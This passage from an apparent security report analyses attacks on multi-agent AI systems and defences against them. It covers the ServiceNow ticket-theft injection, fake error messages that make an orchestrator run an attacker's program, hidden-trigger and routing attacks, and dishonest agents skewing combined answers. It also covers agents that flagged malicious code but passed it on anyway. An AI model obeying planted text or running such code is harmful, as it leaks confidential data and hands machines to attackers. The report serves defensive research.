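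The theft depended above all on the agents acting with the administrator's privileges. If the low-privileged user had started the same agents and made the same request, the record-management agent would have run with that user's privileges, and the platform would have refused to open the restricted ticket, even with the same planted text, team and discovery settings. Discovery did matter in Costello's test, because the summarising agent couldn't edit records. But an administrator with a single agent that could both read tickets and edit records would face the same theft without any recruiting.

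This is another confused deputy problem. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources and used the wrong one. The agents in the ticket test had authority only from the administrator but took instructions from two people. The request to the record-management agent did not distinguish the administrator's wishes from the attacker's.

By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", which means it takes on the roles of whoever invokes it, whether a person, a workflow or a parent agent, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. A junior employee therefore can't use the agent to do things their own account doesn't allow. The alternative is an "AI user", a fixed identity with its own roles, which may exceed those of the person asking. ServiceNow advises customers to use the dynamic setting unless an agent has a specific need for something else. The dynamic setting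 protects a company against users who misuse an agent, but not against text that misleads an agent working for a user with broad permissions.

### ServiceNow's response and later changes

ServiceNow's security team confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. Costello also described it to The Hacker News as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

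That is accurate about each component. The Orchestrator found a capable agent, the agent ran with the privileges of the user who had started the interaction, and no access rule failed. But the combined result is that someone who isn't allowed to read a ticket receives its contents, which no customer would want. Treating the problem as a configuration issue also left each customer to find and change the relevant settings.

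ServiceNow has since added controls over agents' privileges. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes two of them. The first requires administrators to specify who can discover and use each agent, and which identity it runs as. This wouldn't have stopped the ticket test, because the administrator was authorized to use both agents. The second, role masking, was added in December 2025 and is more relevant. An administrator lists the roles that an agent may use, and the agent receives only the listed roles that the invoking user also holds. Chen says this setting is also required, and advises customers to review the access controls on their existing agents.

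The effect depends on what administrators put on the list. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated on 19 November 2026, warns that without a mask an agent still inherits all the roles of the user who triggered it. This inheritance made the ticket test possible. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for the platform version that introduced masking include both new controls but mention no change to automatic teams or discoverable status.

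ServiceNow has also removed the record-management agent from customers' systems because of a separate flaw that Costello found. The flaw let an outsider impersonate any user of a ServiceNow system and run the agent in that user's name. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October 2025, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Customers can still build agents that are just as powerful. Now Assist has become part of ServiceNow Otto, a larger product that the company announced in 2026.

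### Separate teams and human approval

AppOmni recommends separating agents into small teams, each containing only the agents a particular task requires. If the summarising agent were on a team with no agent that could edit records, the Orchestrator would find no agent to do the copying. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it works even if the planted text misleads the model. Small teams may not restrict workflows much, since ServiceNow gives eight to ten agents as the ideal number for a workflow. A stricter approach would also set in advance the order in which agents may call one another, a defence that researchers have developed against attacks on the planning agent.

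Some jobs are hard to divide, however. A help desk may want an agent that reads incoming tickets and closes duplicates. That job combines text from strangers with the power to change records, even if two agents share it. AppOmni accepts that an attacker could still use a successful injection to misuse the capabilities of agents on the same team. Separation also needs maintenance, because an agent newly deployed to a chatbot joins that chatbot's team by default.

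Each tool has a setting for human approval. In supervised mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. AppOmni recommends this mode for every tool that can send email or create, read, update or delete records. A separate system setting can override the tool's setting and make supervised tools run autonomously. This override is off by default, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, and AppOmni advises customers to leave it off.

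With supervised mode on, the administrator in the ticket test would have received a routine request to update a ticket they had just asked an agent to process. They would have had a good chance of catching the theft only if the request showed the text about to go into the ticket and where it came from. Even then, they might not have noticed, and researchers have tested whether human users notice a misbehaving agent.

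Requiring approval for every tool call isn't practical either. If a help desk handles 300 tickets a day and its agent makes three tool calls for each, staff would have to answer 900 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Supervising only the edits might bring that down to 300, but the agent could then read restricted tickets without approval. Such frequent requests are likely to cause alarm fatigue, which South, Marro and colleagues (2025) call prompt fatigue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They suggest fixed rules for common situations and human approval for rare or particularly sensitive ones.

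Asking for approval also works only if the real user answers. In Costello's impersonation attack, the agent asked for confirmation, as it should, but the attacker gave it.

Finally, AppOmni recommends monitoring what agents do and comparing it with the original task. If the task was to write a summary and an agent copied one ticket's text into another, the mismatch would stand out. AppOmni gives no figures for how often its own monitoring product catches such attacks or raises false alarms.

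### Limiting the authority that travels with a task

Teams restrict which agents take part, and approvals determine when a person intervenes. Another approach is to limit an agent's authority to what its current task requires, so that a deceived agent lacks the authority to do what the attacker wants. OpenAI's guidance for organisations that deploy agents lists this among five core principles. Researchers have proposed several ways to do it when one agent passes a task to another.

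South and colleagues' approach to authenticated delegation starts from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one online service limited access to another. For example, a user can authorise a calendar service to read an itinerary held by an airline. The calendar service then uses a token, a piece of data that represents the permission. A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds information about who the user is.

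South and colleagues propose using three linked tokens to extend these standards to agents. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, authorises that agent to act for that user. The user cryptographically signs this token, which contains references to the other two, any limits on the task, and an expiry time or a way to cancel the permission. When the agent contacts a service or another agent, the recipient can check who authorised the agent, what the agent may do, and whether the permission is still valid.

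The limits can describe tasks, such as drafting a report, or resources, such as a particular folder. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits to resources, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting language. A tricked agent still can't open a folder it has no permission to use. Few users want to write formal rules, so South and colleagues propose that a user describe the limits in plain language, a model translate the description into rules, and the user check the rules before they take effect. They leave the reliability of this translation to future work.

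*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) controls which agents may contact one another. Users register themselves and their agents with a central service called the Provider, which also enforces access rules (*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, 2026). Each user writes a contact policy for each of their agents, listing who may contact it and how many one-time keys each contact may have. For example, a policy might allow Alice's calendar agent 15 keys, other calendar agents at her company 10 each, and the company's remaining agents 25 each. If several rules match an agent, the most specific one applies.

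When agent B wants to contact agent A, it goes through these steps:

1. B asks the Provider for access to A. If A's policy allows it and B has keys left, the Provider sends B one of A's one-time keys, along with A's address and certificates.
2. B checks the signatures and contacts A directly. The agents verify each other's identity.
3. Each agent combines its own secret key with the other's public key. The mathematics of this exchange, known as Diffie–Hellman, gives both of them the same shared secret without either having to send it.
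4. A creates an access token for B, with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and encrypts it with the shared secret.
5. B attaches the token to each request. A checks that the token belongs to B, hasn't expired and has requests left.

The Provider doesn't handle the conversation, and B can reuse the token until it runs out. If the policy gives B *b* keys and each token allows *q* requests, B can send at most *b* × *q* requests before A's owner has to provide more keys. With ten keys and 50 requests per token, the limit is 500. Larger numbers mean B contacts the Provider less often, but they also let a compromised agent send more requests. If A's owner notices abuse, they can block B, and the Provider will then give B no more keys.

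Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on scheduling meetings, filing expense reports and writing documents together, with agents in different parts of the world. It added little delay and didn't reduce the agents' success at these tasks. The argument that it resists attack comes from a separate security analysis, which assumes that the Provider follows the rules, that secret keys stay secret, and that attackers can't register agents in other people's names.

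**Credentials that narrow at each handover.** ServiceNow's role masks apply privilege attenuation, the narrowing that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, within a single platform. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* sets out a sequence in which the platform applies a mask to the workflow, then to the agent, and then, for certain tools, to the tool. If *U* is the set of roles that the user holds and each *M* is the set that a mask permits, the roles left at the end are:

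*U* ∩ *M*(workflow) ∩ *M*(agent) ∩ *M*(tool)

The symbol ∩ means that only roles in both sets are kept, so adding another mask can remove roles but never restore them. ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents* confirms that a mask can't give an agent a role that its user lacks. The exception is an agent that runs as an AI user, which receives all the roles of that fixed identity regardless of earlier masks.

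For now, delegated authority is easier to narrow within one vendor's product than between agents from several vendors. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and authority passes only once, from one client to one service. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the user's own token, so that services cannot tell the two apart, or to issue broad, permanent keys. When one agent delegates to another, which then delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension that would record and check such chains.

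### The ticket test under these limits

In Costello's test, the summarising agent reads the planted text and brings in the record-management agent, which reads the restricted ticket and writes its contents into the attacker's ticket. Reading tickets is the summarising agent's job, so no limit can sensibly stop it from reading the planted text. The table shows where each limit would stop the attack and what that depends on, judging from the published designs.

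| Limit | What the system refuses | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Finding the record-management agent | No other agent on the team can copy between tickets |
| Human approval | Any proposed action that the administrator rejects | The administrator notices the problem |
| Role masks | Writing in the attacker's ticket | The record-management agent receives only the summarising agent's reduced roles |
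| Delegation token for one ticket | Reading the restricted ticket | The record-management agent acts under that token |
| SAGA contact policy | Contacting the record-management agent | The policy doesn't admit the summarising agent |

Suppose the platform uses role masks. The administrator can read and edit tickets, the summarising agent's mask permits only reading, and the record-management agent's mask permits both. If the roles pass from one agent to the next, only the permission to read remains, so the platform refuses the edit. It still opens the restricted ticket, because a role that lets an agent read tickets would normally cover that one too. The confidential text reaches the agents but not the attacker.

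If the record-management agent instead takes its roles directly from the administrator's session, it can both read and edit, and the attack succeeds. ServiceNow states that a parent agent can be the invoker, which suggests that the reduced roles carry over. But its published sequence runs from workflow to agent to tool, with no separate step for an agent that the Orchestrator finds along the way, so a customer who relies on masks should test this case. If the record-management agent runs as an AI user with editing rights, masks don't help once the summarising agent has permission to call it.

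A delegation token can be more precise. The administrator could authorise the summarising agent to read only the new ticket, for ten minutes. If the record-management agent presented that token, the ticket system would refuse to open the restricted ticket. But the record-management agent probably has a broader token for its ordinary work, and the request would succeed if it used that one. As in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, the agent should act on each request only with the authority that came with it.

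Under SAGA, the Provider could refuse the summarising agent a key and end the attack before either agent accessed the restricted ticket, provided the owner of the record-management agent had written a narrow policy. But both agents belong to the same company, and a rule that admits every agent there would admit the summarising agent too. SAGA's limits on time and number of requests wouldn't help much after that, because copying a ticket takes only one read and one edit. They are better suited to containing an agent that keeps stealing data over days than to preventing a single theft.

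The ticket test also supports the rule, mentioned in David C's post, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, once the summarising agent had read the attacker's description, neither it nor any agent it recruited could open a ticket that the attacker couldn't. The agent could still summarise the attacker's own ticket, so the rule wouldn't interfere with its task. It would interfere if the agent needed to compare the ticket with similar ones from other users, or if the ticket contained comments from several people with different access.

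### What a valid permission doesn't cover

Suppose an administrator has correctly limited the summarising agent to reading one ticket and reporting on it. Text in the ticket could still persuade the agent to label a trivial complaint as urgent or leave an embarrassing detail out of the summary. No access check would block this, because the agent has permission to write summaries. Similarly, a delegation token lets a hotel confirm that an employee authorised a travel agent to book a room, but doesn't show that the agent looked for a good price.

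These methods also require someone to decide in advance what a task will need. South and colleagues acknowledge that formal rules become long and complex when there are many resources, and that they don't suit open-ended tasks well. If a limit is too tight, the agent fails at legitimate work and users press for more access. ServiceNow lets business units share an agent, and each unit can independently add the roles it needs to the agent's mask. Each addition widens what the agent may do on behalf of any user who holds that role, including in departments that never asked for it.

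An attacker can also try to influence the people who set the limits. In one of the threats to SAGA that Syros and colleagues list, the owner of a hostile agent persuades another user to add it to a contact policy. The Provider would then issue keys to the hostile agent as it would to any other permitted contact, and the user's protection would depend only on the limits on each token and how soon they noticed the abuse.

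## Redirecting the agent that assigns the work

In the Now Assist test, planted text led one agent to seek help from another. An attacker can also mislead the orchestrator about what the job needs next. An orchestrator often plans from the results, step histories, and success or failure reports that other agents send back, without opening web pages or files itself. Control-flow hijacking corrupts this information to change which agents the system calls and in what order.

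### A file that imitates an error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as the text of a document, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. Metadata is valuable to an attacker because the orchestrator uses it to decide what to do next. In their simplest example, a user asks a system to show the contents of a file that an attacker wrote, perhaps a saved email attachment:

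1. The orchestrator asks a file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file contains text that looks like an error message, which claims that nobody can view the file without running it as a program.
3. The file-reading agent passes this text back as the result of its work.
4. The orchestrator takes the error for a real one and asks a different agent, which can run code, to run the file.
5. The program in the file gives the attacker control of the computer.

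The attacker controlled none of these agents. The file-reading agent returned what it found, and the code-running agent carried out its own orchestrator's instruction. But the attacker's text entered the system as the contents of a stranger's file and reached the last agent as a command from the orchestrator, which gave it more authority. Triedman and colleagues class this as a confused deputy attack.

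The attack depends on the orchestrator trying another route when a link is broken or a file won't open. People want that behaviour, so it is hard to remove the weakness without making the orchestrator less useful.

### What the 2025 tests found

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for choosing the next agent: Magentic-One, an orchestrator that keeps a written record of tasks and progress; Selector, an orchestrator without that record; and Round Robin, which gives each agent a turn in a fixed order. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a web page, and the page led it to download and run a program that would give an attacker remote control. For each combination of system and model, the researchers planned 60 runs, using three styles of false error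 message and two wordings of the user's request.

The table gives the attack success rate, defined here as the percentage of runs in which the system ran the attacker's program. CrewAI didn't work with the Gemini models.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
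| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |

The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% for these results, which seems too low. Its web averages for AutoGen match the results of a separate test with local files, so the paper probably swapped the two sets of figures. In the rows above, the averages are 67% to 77% for AutoGen and about 50% for the other two frameworks.

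For comparison, the researchers openly asked the same systems to run such a program. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, while GPT-4o mini ran it in 6% of runs. The Gemini models never refused and ran it in about 40% of runs, so the comparison is less informative for them. The researchers also put three older prompt injection templates in the material that agents read, but these almost never worked. A developer who had tested GPT-4o only with direct requests and known injections would have concluded that it was safe to use in these systems.

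Some agents objected, but the next agent went ahead anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added a warning that the code was malicious, then reported success to the orchestrator, which had the code run. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a comment advising against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

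The attack still worked in 60% to 100% of runs under Round Robin, where the order is fixed and the attacker can't change who goes next. Each agent sees part of the others' earlier messages, and the code-running agent acted on the false report when its turn came. Any agent that acts on other agents' reports is therefore exposed, not just the orchestrator, although the orchestrator does so most often.

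In one smaller experiment, the web page contained only a screenshot of the hostile text, which a text filter could not scan. AutoGen systems still ran the program in 27% to 36% of runs on average. In another, Triedman and colleagues tried to steal personal data on CrewAI, an attack that takes more steps. When the attack came from a web page, it succeeded in 18% to 27% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and 3% to 18% with GPT-4o mini. They suggest that a more capable orchestrator completes long attacks more reliably, as it does other long tasks.

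### Later measurements

All four of those models are now old. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 300 attack cases in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four agents with simulated tools, some of them harmful. When hostile text arrived through a tool or an outside source, the attack succeeded in 27% of cases on average under Magentic-One and 56% under Round Robin. With GPT-4o, the figures were 8% and 50%.

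A central orchestrator protected better against hostile outside text than a fixed rotation did, but it gave little protection against false claims of authority. When the user's request included a statement that it came from someone important, Magentic-One systems carried out the harmful action in 44% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

These results also qualify Triedman and colleagues' finding that ordinary injections hardly work on multi-agent systems. Their test required an agent to run a recognisably malicious program, whereas most harmful actions in TAMAS only require it to call one more tool, so an injection that fails in their test may well succeed in TAMAS.

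*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections delivered through messages between agents still succeed 31% of the time. It also describes routing manipulation, a less noticeable form of hijacking in which work subject to compliance rules goes to a coding agent that has none of those rules. Nothing malicious runs and every agent does its normal job, but the compliance check never happens. There are few other measurements to compare. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), most published attacks target messages or tools, and researchers have barely studied attacks on orchestrators.

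### Deciding the permitted handovers in advance

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman, Wagle and Shmatikov, 2025), from the same research group, proposes a defence called ControlValve. Having a model check whether each step fits the user's task proved unreliable. ControlValve instead adapts control-flow integrity, an established idea in software security that restricts a running program to paths set in advance by a policy.

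Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage defence in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. In the planning stage, a language model uses only trusted information to draw up a graph of permitted handovers and write plain-language conditions for each one. In the second stage, the agents do the work, and ordinary code blocks any proposed call that isn't on the graph. If the call is on the graph, a language model judges whether its content and context meet the conditions.

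For the Lisbon trip, the graph might let the orchestrator call the flight agent, the hotel agent and then the expenses agent. Suppose the hotel agent replies that the booking form will open only if someone runs it as a program. The orchestrator may then try to call a code-running agent, but the graph contains no path to one, so the call fails even if no model detects anything suspicious.

The false request for a €900 deposit is harder to stop. It calls for the expenses agent, which the trip needs, so the code lets it through. The only remaining safeguard is a written condition, perhaps that payments must match the price the employee approved, which a model has to apply correctly. ControlValve therefore gives firm protection only against attacks that need an agent the task doesn't, and relies on a model's judgment to stop misuse of the agents the task does need.

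Villa and colleagues point out that the planning model may write rules that are too loose, which leaves a gap for the rest of the task. Rules that are too tight block legitimate work whenever something unexpected happens.

TAMAS provides weak evidence that assigning tasks early helps. CrewAI systems had higher average safety scores than AutoGen ones, which Kavathekar and colleagues attribute to CrewAI assigning tasks to agents at the start. But one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised CrewAI's average by refusing far more often there. Without it, the centrally orchestrated CrewAI systems score about the same as Magentic-One with the same models.

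### Protected agents in an unprotected system

CaMeL, a 2025 defence for single agents, applies a stricter version of the same idea. It divides an agent's work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists every tool call the task needs. It never receives the tools' output. A quarantined model reads that output, for example to summarise it, but can't call tools. Hostile text in the output may corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

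Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked whether a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built a system of three such agents, all running on GPT-5.2, and planted an instruction in its database to send job applicants' details to an outside email address. A user then asked the orchestrator to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent, which sent the applicants' details to the outside address.

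CaMeL worked properly inside the first two agents, whose programs were the same with and without the attack. It failed at the last handover, when the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and the notification agent's user was the orchestrator, so the planning model treated the attacker's instruction as part of the task. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

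They also prove that the problem is general to systems in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools. An agent that reads untrusted material can include it in instructions to a child, if it has one. If it has a parent, it returns the material to the parent, which can include it in its next instruction, even one to the same agent. In either case, there is some user request for which untrusted text helps decide what an agent does. The proof assumes only that agents can use the result of one call in the next, which is the point of having them cooperate. It doesn't show that such requests are common.

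Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover two channels. One carries the instruction, and the other carries named values, such as the summary. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but not the values, and its program fetches the values when it needs them. The software that runs these programs tracks where each piece of text came from and refuses any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The separate channel for values works something like the marked slots that protect databases from SQL injection.

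The researchers tested the design on MultiAgentDojo, an office and travel benchmark that they adapted for multi-agent systems, with 949 attack cases for each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models. With CaMeL in each agent, that rate fell to 0.2%, and all the successful attacks involved boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded.

### Does safety conflict with flexibility?

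Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness conflict in multi-agent systems. This is plausible, since an orchestrator that can respond to any report can respond to a false one. The multi-CaMeL results can partly test the argument, because the researchers also measured how many ordinary tasks each system completed when not under attack. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
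|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both became safe but lost about two-thirds of their usefulness. The stronger models lost less. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a security benchmark. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%.

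Peters-Gill and colleagues call the performance loss from CaMeL modest for the strongest models, but that understates it. GPT-5.5 lost more than 20 percentage points in the table. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Claude Fable 5 lost 20. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so on that evidence alone, its operator would give up considerable performance for no added security. But MultiAgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the model they face, and adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

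Most of the failures on ordinary tasks happened because the planning model had to write its program before it saw any results, so it couldn't add a step when a result showed that one was needed. In the Lisbon trip, a good planner can foresee that the preferred hotel might be full and include a second choice, but it is less likely to foresee that the client has moved the meeting to Porto. Sometimes the program carried on when it should have stopped. In one case, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, which its parent agent used without detecting the substitution.

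How much a system loses by being made safe thus depends on how much of a job can be predicted, and better models can predict more. Booking travel or paying invoices follows a limited number of paths. Research and debugging don't, because each result determines the next step, and for these tasks Jha and colleagues' claim seems right. An operator could also fix in advance only the handovers that lead to agents able to spend money, send data or run code, and leave the others open. Neither team's results show how well this would work.

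Another approach leaves the orchestrator free to choose but tracks where risky information goes. *SafeFlow* (2026) labels information from protected sources and follows the labels from agent to agent, then decides whether to allow or block a sensitive action. When its checks covered only the local step, 25.4% of attacks succeeded. Extending the checks to everything upstream reduced this to 12.4%, with about as many tasks completed and about as many false alarms.

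Attackers can exploit fixed plans too. If the program says to book the second hotel when the first is full, a false report that the first is full will send the booking to the second. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept this, since the attacker has only selected a path that the plan already allowed. They also note that their software can miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data influences a value. Their guarantee covers only systems arranged as a tree, where each agent has one parent, so it excludes those where agents pass work along with no central planner.

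### Harmless pieces that meet at one agent

Checks on messages can catch an attack only if some message looks wrong. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack into two parts so that neither looks wrong. One part is a short, innocent-looking phrase in the user's request, called the key. The other is text the attacker has hidden in the standing instructions of one remote agent, such as a hotel agent from an outside supplier. The attack works only if the orchestrator sends the compromised agent the segment of the request that contains the key.

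Its success therefore depends on routing, which Arif and colleagues represent with a simple rule. For a segment that concerns the user's account and contains the key,

chance of reaching the compromised agent = *α* + *ρ*, up to a maximum of 1

Here *α* is the system's normal tendency to send account questions to that agent, and *ρ* is how much the key adds to that tendency. If *α* is 0.3 and *ρ* is 0.5, the two parts meet 80% of the time. Without the key, the chance is only *α*, and for segments that don't concern an account it is zero.

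The researchers tested three small open models, with the agents arranged in a star around the orchestrator, a chain, or a more general network. With the two parts in unoptimised positions, the attack worked in 23% to 33% of runs on average, depending on the model. Optimising the position of each part and the value of *ρ* raised the average to between 60% and 65%, and the attack then always worked in at least one arrangement for each model. PromptGuard and Llama Guard, models that screen individual messages for attacks, caught a fair number of the original versions but far fewer of the optimised ones.

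These figures probably overstate the danger. The attacker is assumed to be unable to alter the routing, yet the search could choose *ρ*. A real attacker would have to find a phrase that attracts a real router that strongly. An attack also counted as successful if the compromised agent merely printed a secret marker, and no data left the system. After optimisation, the hidden text produced the marker without the key in up to half of runs in some settings, so an operator who tested the agent repeatedly might have found it.

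An attacker who controls the hotel agent can make it misbehave without waiting for a key. The key helps conceal the attack, because the agent can pass its tests and serve other customers properly until the right request arrives. A defence that follows information between agents, as SafeFlow does, suits this attack better than a filter on single messages. But half of the attack is inside another company's agent, which the orchestrator's operator can't inspect. The operator can still restrict what happens after the agent replies and keep account details out of segments that don't need them.

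### Crafted answers and how a manager combines them

An orchestrator can rely less on any one agent by giving the same subtask to several and combining their answers. Dishonest agents then have to influence the combined answer. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies this attack and a defence against it in systems where a manager agent sends each subtask to ten agents with the same role.

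In the response manipulation attack, the attacker first tests false answers on a private imitation of the manager. One model writes these answers for the dishonest agents. The imitation manager combines them with honest answers, real or simulated, and another model scores the result and suggests improvements. After up to 15 rounds, the dishonest agents submit the best set to the real manager.

Wang and colleagues made two of the ten agents in one group dishonest and ran 100 tasks in each of the five TAMAS fields, using recent models such as GPT-5.6. When the attacker knew the honest answers, the manager's model and its method of combining answers, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against existing methods. An attacker who knew none of this still did well against a manager that simply summarised the ten answers. On news tasks, the final result was wrong 61% of the time, and in a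 separate test it matched the attacker's chosen falsehood 49% of the time. Two dishonest agents can outweigh eight honest ones because the model summarising the answers can be swayed by how persuasive they are.

The proposed defence, SecMAS, takes the choice away from the model. Software compares the meanings of each pair of answers, using the same kind of numerical representation as tool shortlists, and rates their similarity on a scale whose maximum is 1. It then gives every answer a score:

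score of an answer = the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers most like it

The group has *m* agents, of which at most *f* might be dishonest. The manager uses only the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and at most two dishonest ones, each answer's score comes from its six closest neighbours. Two dishonest agents can raise each other's scores by submitting matching answers, but at least five of each one's six neighbours will still be honest. An honest answer can have six honest neighbours, since there are seven other honest answers.

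In the experiments, SecMAS reduced the success of every attack to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the rule and optimised against it. When there was no attack, the systems performed about as well with SecMAS as with other methods.

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, though it is weaker than the experiments suggest. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − *ε* to the correct answer, the chosen one has a similarity above 1 − *C*²*ε*, where

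*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2) / (*m* − 2*f* − 1))

For ten agents, two of them dishonest, *C*² is about 10. Guaranteeing a similarity of 0.8 would then require each honest answer to have a similarity of about 0.98, and long answers in ordinary prose may not agree that closely. The formula also fails once half the group is dishonest, because the number under the root no longer makes sense.

The operator therefore has to know roughly how many agents could be dishonest. If the ten come from an open registry, an attacker who can register agents cheaply may supply most of them, as with the planted tools that filled a shortlist. Even if all ten are honest, they may rely on the same false web page, in which case their answers will agree and the rule will select a wrong one. Using ten agents instead of one also multiplies the cost of each subtask.

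Similarity of meaning is also a poor guide to some errors. The attackers' target answers in these tests differed substantially from the correct ones, so the experiments didn't cover small changes. The software would rate two messages as almost identical if they confirmed the same hotel booking but gave different bank account numbers. Some tasks also have more than one right answer. If the orchestrator asks ten hotel agents for a room in Lisbon, SecMAS will favour the most typical offer, and might discard the cheapest room because no other agent found it.

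## One malicious agent in a chain with no central planner

ControlValve and multi-CaMeL protect systems in which a planner or parent agent directs the others. Hop-by-hop delegation has no such agent. A dishonest agent in the chain does part of the planning itself whenever the job reaches it, so it doesn't have to mislead a planner. In November 2026, Laws and colleagues reported how much damage one such agent can do and proposed a way to identify it from a signed record of the job.

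### What one agent passes to the next

In their model, every message between agents has three parts:

message = (*Q*, *C*, *R*)

Here *Q* is the user's original task, *C* is the work completed so far, and *R* is the work that remains. The agent that receives the message does whatever part of *R* it can, adds the result to *C*, updates *R*, and sends the message to an agent of its choice. It may also pass the job on without doing any of it. When an agent judges that nothing remains, it writes the final answer and sends it to the user.

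For the Lisbon trip, the flight agent might receive the whole request as *R*. It books a flight, records the arrival time and price in *C*, and writes that someone still has to book two nights near the client's office and file the expenses. The hotel agent works from that description and can check the flight agent's decisions only by comparing the description with the employee's original request.

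Each agent has a capability vector, a list of numbers that rate its proficiency at a fixed set of skills. Ordinary software picks the first agent:

first agent = the agent *a* with the highest value of sim(*c*(*Q*), *c*(*a*))

where *c*(*Q*) lists the skills that the user says the task needs, *c*(*a*) is the agent's capability vector, and sim measures how closely the two match. After that, each agent's language model chooses the next agent. It sees its neighbours' advertised capabilities and a few similar past jobs, which software retrieves from the agent's own memory. These memories help an agent delegate well, but they are also worth stealing, because they contain earlier users' tasks.

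The model is a simplified version of AgentNet, the system that Laws and colleagues attacked. In *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), each agent has a router, which decides whether to forward a task, split it or carry it out, and an executor, which does the work. The agents first train on tasks with known answers. The system adjusts their capability ratings based on their successes, and the agents store successful jobs in memory. The only change Laws and colleagues made was to stop agents from reading their neighbours' memories, which AgentNet's code had allowed. This had no measurable effect on accuracy.

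### Tasks that no agent can solve alone

The test tasks came from HiddenBench, a benchmark based on a type of experiment on human groups and introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025). In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people: a city across a bridge, a town through a tunnel, or a hill. All four know facts that make the city and the town look better than the hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a large fire has blocked the truck. The agents must combine these four facts to see that they should choose the hill.

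This suits a study of delegation because an agent that ends the job early, or passes on a false fact, deprives the group of something it needs. Laws and colleagues trained each team of four agents on 20 tasks and tested it five times on each of 20 new ones, giving 100 runs for each attack and each model. In every attacked run, one randomly chosen agent was malicious.

The agents ran on either gpt-6.1-sol, a proprietary model, or Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight one. Without an attacker, the gpt-6.1-sol teams answered correctly in 91 runs and the Qwen teams in 38. When Li and colleagues tested 15 older models in group discussions, the groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Laws and colleagues attribute the higher gpt-6.1-sol score to progress in models, but their agents had also practised on similar tasks and passed work along instead of holding a discussion.

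### Attacks that change the answer

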